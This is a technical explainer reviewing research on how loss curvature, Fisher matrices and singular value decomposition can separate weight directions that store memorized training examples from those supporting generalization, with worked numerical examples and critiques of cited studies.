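# Separating memorizing and generalizing weight directions by loss curvature and spectral decomposition

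## What is a weight direction, and what counts as memorization?

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of this knowledge, such as the rules of English word order or what a dog looks like, applies to new inputs. Other knowledge is specific to individual training examples, which a language model can sometimes reproduce word for word. Both kinds are stored in the same tables of weights, called weight matrices, and nothing in a matrix marks which entries hold which kind.

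Researchers have tried to separate memorization from general ability by rewriting each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and ranking the pieces. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) ranks them by loss curvature, roughly how sharply the model's errors grow when a piece changes. Other work ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each piece. Either ranking helps only if reciting training text depends mainly on pieces at one end and general ability depends mainly on pieces at the other.

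### Splitting a matrix into parts

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, writes the main step of a layer as s = Wa + b. Here W is the weight matrix, b is a list of constants, and a is the activation vector, which lists the outputs of the previous layer's units (or neurons). The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of s and passes the result on.

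Take a matrix small enough to work by hand, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the activation vector (1, 0) into (3, 1). The same matrix is the sum of two others: part A, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and part B, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each part has rank one, meaning that it is a column multiplied by a row, so that every output it can produce is a multiple of one fixed vector. Part A responds only to the share of the input that lies along (1, 1), and its output also lies along (1, 1). Part B does the same along (1, −1). Deleting part B changes the output for (1, 0) from (3, 1) to (2, 2), but other inputs fare differently:

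| Activation vector | Output of the whole matrix | Output without part B | Output with the first input neuron silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (1, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (−1, −3) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

Suppose ordinary text produces activations along (1, 1) and one memorized sentence produces (1, −1). Deleting part B removes the layer's response to the sentence without changing its response to ordinary text, even though both inputs use both neurons. Silencing either neuron would corrupt both responses. Most real activations are more like (1, 0), which is a mix of the two directions, so deleting part B removes only some of the layer's response to them.

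A matrix can be split into rank-one parts in infinitely many ways. Silencing a neuron deletes one part of the column-by-column split. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), that split is the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) plus the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 3). So the choice of split determines what an edit can separate.

The best-known choice is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It writes any matrix as

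W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is an input direction of length one, each u is an output direction of length one, and σ, the singular value, is the strength with which the matrix carries the one into the other. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In the example the singular values are 4 for part A and 2 for part B. Input and output directions happen to coincide there because the matrix is symmetric; in general they differ.

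An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The singular vectors of W are the eigenvectors of WWᵀ and WᵀW, as the textbook chapter *Image Processing by Linear Algebra* explains. In the example, WᵀW has rows (10, 6) and (6, 10). It sends (1, 1) to (16, 16) and (1, −1) to (4, −4), so its eigenvalues are 16 and 4, the squares of the singular values of W.

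Keeping the k rank-one parts with the largest singular values gives the closest possible rank-k match to the original entries, but the resulting matrix may still behave differently. Unlike curvature, SVD does not take the data into account. It uses only the matrix, regardless of which activation vectors reach it in practice or what later layers do with the result. A part with a small singular value may therefore still matter on real inputs.

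### Sharp and flat

The loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over many examples. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how those slopes change as the weights move. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of all weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along them.

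A model with two weights might have a loss of 50x² + 0.5y² near the end of training, where x and y are the distances of the two weights from their values at the minimum. The Hessian of this loss has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5, so its direction is called sharp. Moving the second weight by the same amount raises the loss by only 0.005, so its direction is called flat.

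Turning the bowl by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). The curvatures are still 100 and 1, but they now belong to combinations of weights. Raising both weights by 0.1 raises the loss by 1.0, whereas raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by the same amount raises it by only 0.01. Changing either weight alone by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.25, so the loss is sensitive to each weight but nearly flat along one direction. The term "weight direction" covers both a rank-one part and an axis in the space of weights because a rank-one matrix of the same shape as W specifies a change to all the entries of W together, in fixed proportions.

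Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the closely related Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's predictions change with its weights. For a given input, let p(c) be the probability the model gives to output c, and let g be the gradient of log p(c) with respect to the weights. The Fisher matrix F is the sum of p(c)ggᵀ over all possible outputs, averaged over many inputs. For a small change δ in the weights, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) equates F with the Hessian of that divergence.

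Martens shows that, for negative log-likelihood losses, F equals the Hessian of the loss averaged over labels drawn from the model's own predictions instead of the labels in the data. F and the ordinary Hessian therefore agree to the extent that the model's predictions match the data. F has two practical advantages. Computing it requires no labels, as Merullo and colleagues note, and it has no negative eigenvalues, so every direction has a curvature of zero or more and the ranking from sharp to flat is unambiguous.

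"Flat" always means flat on the inputs that went into the average, and a different collection of text or images gives a different matrix. Curvature also describes small movements, whereas deleting a part can be a large one. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, raise this as a puzzle about the whole approach, which uses a local quantity to choose directions for an edit that is not local.

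The size of the Fisher matrix is also an obstacle. It has one row and one column for every weight, so for the 86-million-weight image classifier that Merullo and colleagues train, it would have over seven quadrillion entries. They therefore use an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one weight matrix at a time and whose eigenvectors are all rank-one parts.

### Memorization in language models

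The usual test for memorization in language models is exact continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if a k-token prefix directly precedes it in the training data and the model produces the string from that prefix under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same text. In the paper's example, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorized the number. Below, verbatim memorization means the ability to reproduce a training string in this way, and recitation means doing so.

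Merullo and colleagues apply the test to OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. They prompt the model with 64 tokens of a training document and ask for the next 48. For a separate set of famous historical quotations, they ask only for the last eight tokens of each.

Whether a sequence counts as memorized depends on the lengths of the prompt and the continuation. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards duplicated text, a model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The length of the continuation matters even more, because a fluent model can get a short one right without having seen it. Carlini and colleagues checked for this by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, while a model of similar size that had trained on the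 text completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turn that check into a calibrated test. They compare Wikipedia passages from the training data of the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 with similar passages from entries that postdate that data. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, and the estimated false-positive rate from the later passages was 1.84%. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one later passage behind the second figure turned out to overlap with the training data. By this standard, a 48-token recitation is good evidence of memorization and an eight-token one is much weaker evidence. Merullo and colleagues defend their short test by arguing that quotations have one canonical wording,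 which is reasonable, but some endings may still be easy to guess.

Testing for exact continuation also misses some memorized text. Cooper and colleagues computed the probability that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gives to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code*, and compared it with the highest probability the model gives to original prose in a later book by the same author. By that comparison, the model has memorized 68.5% of the novel, but it would be likely to produce only 12.3% of the novel verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A model that stops reproducing a passage after an edit may therefore still have memorized much of it.

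A model that recites a passage may not have stored all of it. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) traces which tokens of a recitation depend on the prompt that triggers it. Some tokens do not, which suggests the model stores part of the sequence and fills in the rest with ordinary language modelling.

### Memorization in image classifiers

Memorization is easier to isolate in image classifiers, because the experimenter can force it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones. Standard networks still reached zero training error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but their accuracy on new images was about 10%, the same as guessing. No rule connects the images to the random labels, so the networks must have memorized the labels.

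The later experiments use a milder version, in which only some labels are wrong. Merullo and colleagues give random labels to 10% of the images in ImageNet, a much larger collection. Bernstein and colleagues do the same to 10% of CIFAR-10, but always choose one of the nine wrong classes so that no altered label is right by accident. In a second experiment, they add 500 images of pure random noise, each with a random label. Noise images differ from mislabelled photographs because a network can't use general knowledge, such as what dogs look like, to process them.

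With label noise, the experimenter knows exactly which examples the network had to memorize. They also know the true label of each mislabelled photograph, so they can check whether an edit that removes the false answer restores the correct one.

Language has no such line. A model can only have learned from its data that Paris is the capital of France, yet it can state this fact in sentences it never saw. Merullo and colleagues place such facts between recitation and reasoning. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented facts for studying how models acquire knowledge, separates verbatim memorization from factual memorization, and its experiments show that models often learn a fact without memorizing any document that contains it. Stock phrases pose the opposite problem, because a model can reproduce them exactly, but so could any competent speaker. Calling everything outside the recitation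 set "general" would therefore group facts, stock phrases and reasoning together.

### Shared neurons

Earlier attempts to locate memories mostly looked for neurons. This worked fairly well in image classifiers, where *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini et al., 2023) found that the memory of an example often depends on only about five neurons or channels. It has been harder in language models. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan trained small models on simple children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In a comparison run, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then searched for the responsible neurons and silenced them. Removing the random strings did little damage to the model's general ability. Removing the natural stories did more, and one of the two search methods largely failed to remove them.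 Models seem to use the same neurons for ordinary prose whether or not they have memorized it.

As the small matrix above illustrates, two kinds of content can share every neuron and still lie along different directions. The curvature and singular-value studies provide evidence on whether memorized and general content do so in real networks. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that training does not settle on a solution that keeps memories in their own subspace. This gives some reason for doubt, because a better choice of directions cannot undo that kind of overlap. Bernstein and colleagues still expect at least a partial separation, because a general mechanism serves many examples while a memory serves few, and this difference should show up in curvature averaged over the data.

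## Why do memorized examples look sharp one at a time?

The first studies of curvature and memorization looked at single training examples and found that the loss curves sharply at memorized ones. This seems to conflict with a method that looks for memorization in flat weight directions. One reason is that most of the single-example studies measure input curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the input changes. They keep the weights fixed and vary the input, such as the pixels of a photograph.

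*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) measured the gradient of the loss with respect to individual training examples. The gradient was large for only a few examples when a network trained on real data, but for most examples when it trained on random data, which it could only memorize.

### A score for each example

To check whether curvature tracks memorization, researchers need a separate measure of how far a network has memorized each example. The usual one is a score that Vitaly Feldman proposed and that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang computed for two image collections in 2020. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is

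mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on all the data answers yᵢ] − Pr[a model trained without example i answers yᵢ]

where both models receive xᵢ and the probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Take a photograph of a dog with the label "cat". A network that trains on it until it makes no errors will answer "cat", and a network that never saw it will almost certainly answer "dog", so the score is close to 1. For an ordinary photograph of a dog with the right label, both networks answer "dog" and the score is close to 0. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the score as the influence of an example on itself.

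A correctly labelled photograph of a very unusual dog can also score high, because the network can't learn to recognize it from the other examples. Memorization in this sense can be useful. According to *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), Feldman gave conditions under which a model must memorize to generalize well, and Feldman and Zhang found that classifiers lose accuracy when they train without the high-scoring examples.

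The scores take a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of models, leaving out a random share of the data each time. Curvature attracted interest largely as a substitute that takes less computation.

### Estimating curvature without a Hessian

A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so the Hessian of the loss with respect to one image has about 9.4 million entries. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) nudge the image in a random direction and measure how much the gradient changes, which avoids building the full Hessian.

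Let v be a random probe, a list of +1s and −1s as long as the input, and let h be a small step. The difference between two gradients then approximates the product of the Hessian H and the probe:

Hv ≈ [∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)] / h

The squared length of Hv, averaged over many probes, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. Squaring keeps upward curvature in one direction from cancelling downward curvature in another. Suppose an input has only two pixels and its Hessian has rows (0, 3) and (3, 0). The eigenvalues are 3 and −3, which add up to zero even though the loss is curved. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) give Hv = (3, 3) and Hv = (−3, 3), which both have a squared length of 18, the same as 3² + (−3)².

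Garg and colleagues also average over training. With n probes and T epochs (passes through the training data), their score is

Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σₜ Σⱼ ‖∇L(x + hvⱼ) − ∇L(x)‖²

where the gradients are with respect to the input and use the weights at epoch t. They drop the division by h because they only want to compare examples. Ten probes with h = 0.001 worked well, and the whole calculation needs only ordinary gradients from one training run.

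### Sharp images are rare, ambiguous or mislabelled

Garg and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet18, until it made no errors on its training data. The images with the lowest curvature were easy to recognize, while those with the highest were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, such as handwritten digits halfway between a 4 and a 9.

They compared their scores with Feldman and Zhang's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.72 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity exaggerates the agreement here, because curvature scores are never negative and memorization scores mostly aren't either, and even unrelated lists of positive numbers have a positive cosine similarity. For two unrelated lists spread evenly between 0 and 1, it's about 0.75. The real scores are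 more skewed, which lowers the similarity expected by chance, but a correlation would have been a better test.

The match got worse when Garg and colleagues turned off weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages memorization. They traced this partly to pairs of identical images with different labels, which accounted for 36 of the 60 sharpest images in CIFAR-100. A network can't learn a general rule that gives both labels. Feldman and Zhang did not find high memorization scores for these pairs, possibly because their models had not memorized all of the training data.

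In a cleaner test, Garg and colleagues changed between 1% and 10% of the labels and ranked the images by curvature. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For comparison, they ranked the images by the network's lack of confidence and by Confident Learning, an existing method for finding label errors.

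| Dataset | Wrong labels | Curvature | Confident Learning | Lack of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 92.4% | 84.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 84.6% | 83.4% |

A mislabelled image sits among similar images with a different label. To fit it, the network has to bend its decision boundary tightly around that image, so a small change to the image can change the network's prediction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. The boundary is nearly straight where neighbouring points have the same label and complicated where the classes mix.

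An example's curvature also depends on when in training it is measured. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images rose until the network began to overfit, around epoch 20, then fell as the network mostly became more confident. For a two-class model that gives the training label probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw output is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A memorized example can therefore have low curvature because the network gives its label a probability near 1. The most memorized images stayed sharper than average at every epoch, but averaging curvature over training gave a more reliable ranking than using only the final epoch.

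### A bound on memorization

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason for the match. Their main theorem is that, with high probability,

|mem(i)| ≤ (1/L) · E[Curv(i)] + c₁

Here L is the largest possible loss, and E[Curv(i)] is the expected input curvature at example i in a model trained without that example. The proof expands the loss around an example to second order. If the displacements average to zero, the slope term vanishes, leaving the curvature term.

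The remaining term, c₁, is the same for every example:

c₁ = [ρE‖α‖³/6 + mβ + (4m − 1)γ + 2(m − 1)Δ] / L

The number of training examples is m. The other quantities come from the theorem's assumptions:

- β limits how much the expected loss on new data changes when one example is left out.
- γ limits the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data.
- Δ limits how much worse the model is than the best possible predictor.
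- ρ limits how quickly the Hessian changes from one input to another.
- α is the displacement between two nearby training examples, which the data must contain.

The theorem doesn't require the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped), which is an advantage for neural networks. But three of the terms grow with m. With 50,000 training images, a gap γ of 1% of L adds about 2,000 to c₁, while no memorization score can exceed 1. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on any image's score on a realistic training set. Even a tight version would only be an upper bound, so an example could be sharp without being memorized.

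The evidence for a linear relation comes from the experiments. Ravikumar and colleagues averaged each image's curvature across models released by Feldman and Zhang, using 1,000 models for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. They sorted the images into 50 bins by memorization score and plotted each bin's average score against its highest curvature. The points lay close to a line except at the extremes, especially on ImageNet. Plotting the maximum suits an upper bound, but it hides how much curvature varies among images with similar scores. Each model was also trained on a random 70% of the data, so an image's average includes models that had trained on it, whereas the theorem concerns only models that had not.

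The paper also connects both quantities to differential privacy, a guarantee that no single example has much effect on the trained model. Under ε-differential privacy, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that this limits the memorization score to at most 1 − e^(−ε), and the average input curvature to at most L(m + 1)(1 − e^(−ε)) plus another constant. The limit on memorization is 0.63 for ε = 1 and more than 0.9999 for ε = 10, so only strict privacy restricts memorization much. In the curvature experiment, ε ran from 5 to 100, and curvature fitted the predicted curve well. But 1 − e^(−ε) only rises from 0.993 to about 1 over that range, so nearly all of the curve's shape comes from L, which they had fitted separately as a function of ε.

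Feldman and Zhang's score may not be the right standard for memorization, and a measure that matches it may not match other definitions. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how accurately a network predicts random labels for its training images, and finds no correlation between this accuracy and Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100. It argues that their score measures generalization rather than memorization.

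### Image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step, and it sometimes reproduces a training image. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether input curvature could reveal this copying without generating thousands of images. They trained models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on sets of 128 or 10,240 pictures of faces. To measure copying directly, they generated 10,000 images and counted one as memorized if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

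Curvature averaged over the training images rose along with the memorized fraction, but it started rising before any copying appeared. Comparing training images with held-out ones showed the onset more clearly. In the face models, the two average curvatures moved together at first and separated at about the point where copying began to rise sharply. The loss on held-out images did not reveal memorization in the ImageNet models, since it kept falling while they memorized. Sule and colleagues suggest using the gap in curvature to decide when to stop training, though they concede that the gap peaks when memorization is already high.

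Curvature was much less informative about individual images. Copied images had higher curvature than uncopied ones when memorization began, but once the model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how often it was copied. One possible reason comes from the paper's theorem, which bounds the effect of leaving an image out of training by a term that multiplies curvature by the squared distance to the nearest other training image. Two equally sharp images can therefore have very different bounds if only one has a close neighbour. Sule and colleagues call the bound a plausibility argument, and it contains a constant that can grow with the size of the training set.

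They tested it by removing the ten most memorized images and retraining. For most of training, the curvature around those images in the new model roughly followed the difference in loss between the two models, but late in training it no longer did.

Gu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *TACO*, find a related signal during image generation. In the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, they measure how the prompt's effect on each denoising step curves as the unfinished image changes. In memorized samples, this curvature rises sharply near the end of generation and stays in the same parts of the picture, which helps to locate copied regions. It is a curvature of the denoising process, not of the training loss.

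### Flat plateaus after unlearning

Language models raise a further difficulty because text comes in discrete tokens, which can't be shifted by a small amount. *REMIND* (Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson, 2026) instead replaces some tokens with similar ones and measures how the loss varies across the variants. It studies unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. It finds that unlearned texts lie in flat regions, where the loss barely changes between variants, while texts the model should still remember lie in sharper ones.

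Texts that the model never saw also have sharp neighbourhoods, so sharpness does not identify a memorized text. The flat neighbourhood around an unlearned text seems to result from the unlearning procedure. It may even make the unlearning detectable, since a model that had never trained on the text would not be unusually flat around it.

The 2025 preprint *REMIND* used a classifier to sort texts into remembered, unlearned and unseen, based on 14 statistics about the losses of 15 variants of each text. Its average AUROC was about 82%, or about 75% on paraphrased texts. For one unlearning method on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the classifier separated unlearned texts from the others with an AUROC above 98%. That benchmark has no matching set of unseen texts, so part of this result may come from differences between kinds of text. The AUROC was between 54% and 59%, little better than guessing,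 on a set of book passages and on the smaller of two sets of facts about invented authors.

### From the input to the weights

Editing a model requires directions in its weights, but almost all the evidence so far concerns the input. The two are connected because a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. If an activation vector a moves by δ, the layer's output changes by Wδ. Adding the rank-one matrix (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖² to W changes the output for a by the same amount.

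Suppose again that the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and that a memorized sentence produces the activation (1, −1). Increasing this activation by 10% affects only that sentence. Strengthening part B of the weights by 10% has the same effect on the sentence, but it also affects every other input that has some component along (1, −1).

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the same multiplication to derive an inequality. If f is the output of a network and W₁ is its first weight matrix, then

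‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

This inequality is about slopes, but it extends to curvature in a simple case. Suppose the network has a single output f, the loss is half the squared error, and the network fits an example exactly. The loss at that example then has only one non-zero curvature with respect to the input, equal to the squared length of f's gradient with respect to the input. The same holds for the weights. Squaring the inequality shows that an example with high input curvature must also have high curvature in the first layer's weights, unless the input is small.

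The converse fails even for the simplest model, f = w·x. Its input curvature, ‖w‖², is the same for every example, while its weight curvature, ‖x‖², varies between examples, so input curvature can't be used to rank examples by weight curvature. Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between average input gradients and average weight gradients, but they compared networks trained with different settings, not examples within one network. Classifiers and language models also use a different loss and rarely fit their data exactly.

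Another weakness of weight curvature is that it depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's can change the curvature while leaving every prediction the same. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), rescaling a network changed its largest Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting its robustness. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes an input-space measure partly to avoid this problem. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) instead corrects the weight Hessian for the size of the weights, and shows that the result approximates robustness to changes in a layer's features. Scale matters less when comparing examples within a single layer, because rescaling the layer multiplies every example's curvature by the same factor.

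### Single examples measured in the weights

Few studies measure the weight curvature of single examples directly. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) do so for language models in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, comparing correct answers with confident errors. They compute the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until the vector lines up with the sharpest direction. On average, the eigenvalue was 2.5 times larger for the errors than for the correct answers.

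Liew and colleagues interpret the errors as memorized noise, but they do not trace them to particular training texts, and a confident error differs from a recited passage. A small difference in confidence between the two groups could also cause some of the gap, since curvature falls as confidence rises.

One of the scores in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, GraNd, is the length of an example's loss gradient with respect to the weights. On CIFAR-100, it did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's memorization values. GraNd measures slope, not curvature, so this doesn't refute the link between curvature and memorization, but it's a reason not to assume that every kind of sensitivity in the weights tracks memorization. Bernstein and colleagues use the Fisher matrices of single images to remove those images from a classifier one at a time.

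*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) estimates how much a model's prediction for a training text would change if the text had less weight in training. It multiplies the text's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the whole training loss, so gradient components along flat directions count for more. For example, a component of length one contributes 0.01 along a sharp direction with curvature 100, and 1 along a flat direction with curvature 1. The derivation assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is false for deep networks, so the estimate is only an approximation.

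The method of Merullo and colleagues differs from most of this work by measuring curvature with respect to the weights and by averaging it over a dataset. After averaging, the memorized content shows up in the flat directions.

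## Why do memories become flat when curvature is averaged over the data?

Changing the weights along some directions can strongly affect the loss on one training example and have no effect on the others. The loss curves sharply along such a direction for that one example, but it is nearly flat when averaged over the whole dataset, because the average includes all the examples the direction doesn't affect.

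### Dividing by the number of examples

The Fisher matrix of a dataset with N examples is the average of N matrices, one for each example:

F = (1/N)(F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N)

If u is a weight direction of length one, the curvature along it is uᵀFu, which is also an average:

uᵀFu = (1/N)(uᵀF₁u + uᵀF₂u + … + uᵀF_Nu)

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 examples, a shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every example would have an average curvature of 1. A private direction with a curvature of 50 on one memorized example and 0 on the other 999 would have an average curvature of 0.05. The private direction would be 50 times sharper than the shared one on the memorized example, but 20 times flatter on average over the dataset.

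Bernstein and colleagues argue that directions that encode general features should line up across examples and add together, while directions that encode single examples should be nearly at right angles to one another and shrink by a factor of about N. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language companion to the paper by Merullo and colleagues, describes a flat direction as one where changing the weights affects the loss on very few examples.

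The argument depends on how many examples use a direction and doesn't require memorized examples to be sharp. A private direction with a curvature of only 1 would average 0.001, which is even flatter. A rare fact or a seldom-used skill could also look flat because few examples use its direction.

This flattening requires the private directions to be close to perpendicular. Suppose each of the 1,000 examples has a private direction with a curvature of 50, and the cosine between any two of these directions is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Each of the other examples then adds 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 to the curvature along the first example's direction, which raises the average there from 0.05 to about 0.55. Random directions in a space of millions of weights are much closer to perpendicular, but the directions that store similar examples may not be random. In the network that Bernstein and colleagues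 trained with wrong labels, mislabelled and clean images contribute in a constant ratio across the spectrum. One possible reason is that a mislabelled photograph still shares features with other photographs.

In practice, the average covers only a sample of the training data. For their image classifier, Merullo and colleagues use 10,000 images, less than 1% of ImageNet. Most memorized images are not in the sample, so their private directions have no curvature in the average unless images in the sample also use them.

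### Dilution without cancellation

Averaging dilutes private curvature without removing any of it. An example's contribution to the Fisher matrix along a direction u is the sum of p(c)(u·g)² over the possible outputs c, where p(c) is the probability of the output and g is the gradient of its log probability. Probabilities and squares are never negative, so the private directions can't "largely cancel" in the average, as Merullo and colleagues write they do.

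If each of the 1,000 examples has its own private direction with a curvature of 50, and these directions are perpendicular, the average matrix has 1,000 directions with a curvature of 0.05 each. Their combined curvature mass is 50, compared with 1 for the shared direction. Private directions can therefore hold most of the curvature mass even though each looks flat.

Cancellation is possible in the ordinary Hessian. For a network with a single output f, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, split the Hessian of the loss ℓ on one example into two parts:

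∇²ℓ = ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

Here ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to f. The first part is never negative for the usual losses, but the second can have either sign. Averaging the first part alone gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian. For standard language models, this is the same matrix as the Fisher, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

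### A few large eigenvalues and a bulk near zero

Researchers studying how networks train had already found spectra with this general shape. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2016) computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks and found a large group near zero, called the bulk, and a few much larger outliers. The bulk depended on the size of the network, and the outliers depended on the data.

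Sagun and colleagues explained the bulk of near-zero eigenvalues by comparing the number of examples with the number of weights. They argued that the second part of the Hessian is small enough to ignore near the end of training. Each example then adds one rank-one matrix, so N examples can produce at most N non-zero eigenvalues, and a network with M weights has at least M − N directions with no curvature. Many flat directions may therefore hold no memory, since the network's fit to the data doesn't depend on them. Sagun and colleagues also trained networks to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, and the number of outlier eigenvalues matched the number of clusters.

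These networks had only thousands of weights, and *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) questioned whether the pattern would hold in modern ones. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, found it in much larger image classifiers and traced the outliers to class averages. The gradients of the network's outputs cluster by class, and the cluster centres approximately predict the largest eigenvalues. All the images in a class share its centre, so averaging over the data should leave the outlier directions sharp. The split into two groups is a simplification, though. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) points out that some published spectra contain more than one bulk.

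In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) estimated complete spectra and found that more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. The outliers were prominent only in networks without batch normalization, a common step that rescales activations during training. In one such network, the eigenvalues near zero still made up almost half of the sum of all eigenvalues' absolute values. Dilution would produce this pattern, but Ghorbani and colleagues did not test whether the near-zero directions held memories.

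Language models have an even wider range of curvatures. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) estimates that the largest Gauss-Newton eigenvalue of the 7-billion-weight Llama 1 is about 1,600, while the average is about 0.0000057. The largest is nearly 300 million times the average, but it accounts for only about 4% of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

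### Repeated text

If k of the N examples are copies of one passage, the average curvature of that passage's private direction is k/N times its curvature on a single copy. In the dataset of 1,000 examples, twenty copies of the memorized example bring the average back to 20 × 50/1,000 = 1, the same as the shared direction. The averaging argument therefore predicts that heavily duplicated text will not look flat. A method that removes flat directions could then leave this text memorized, and Carlini and colleagues found that language models are especially likely to memorize duplicated text.

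However, twenty copies in 1,000 is 2% of the data, and very few passages make up that much of a real training set. Twenty copies among billions of documents would leave a private direction very flat, unless it was far more than 50 times sharper on its own example than the shared directions. Duplication should move a passage up the curvature ranking, but whether an edit removes it depends on the edit's cutoff.

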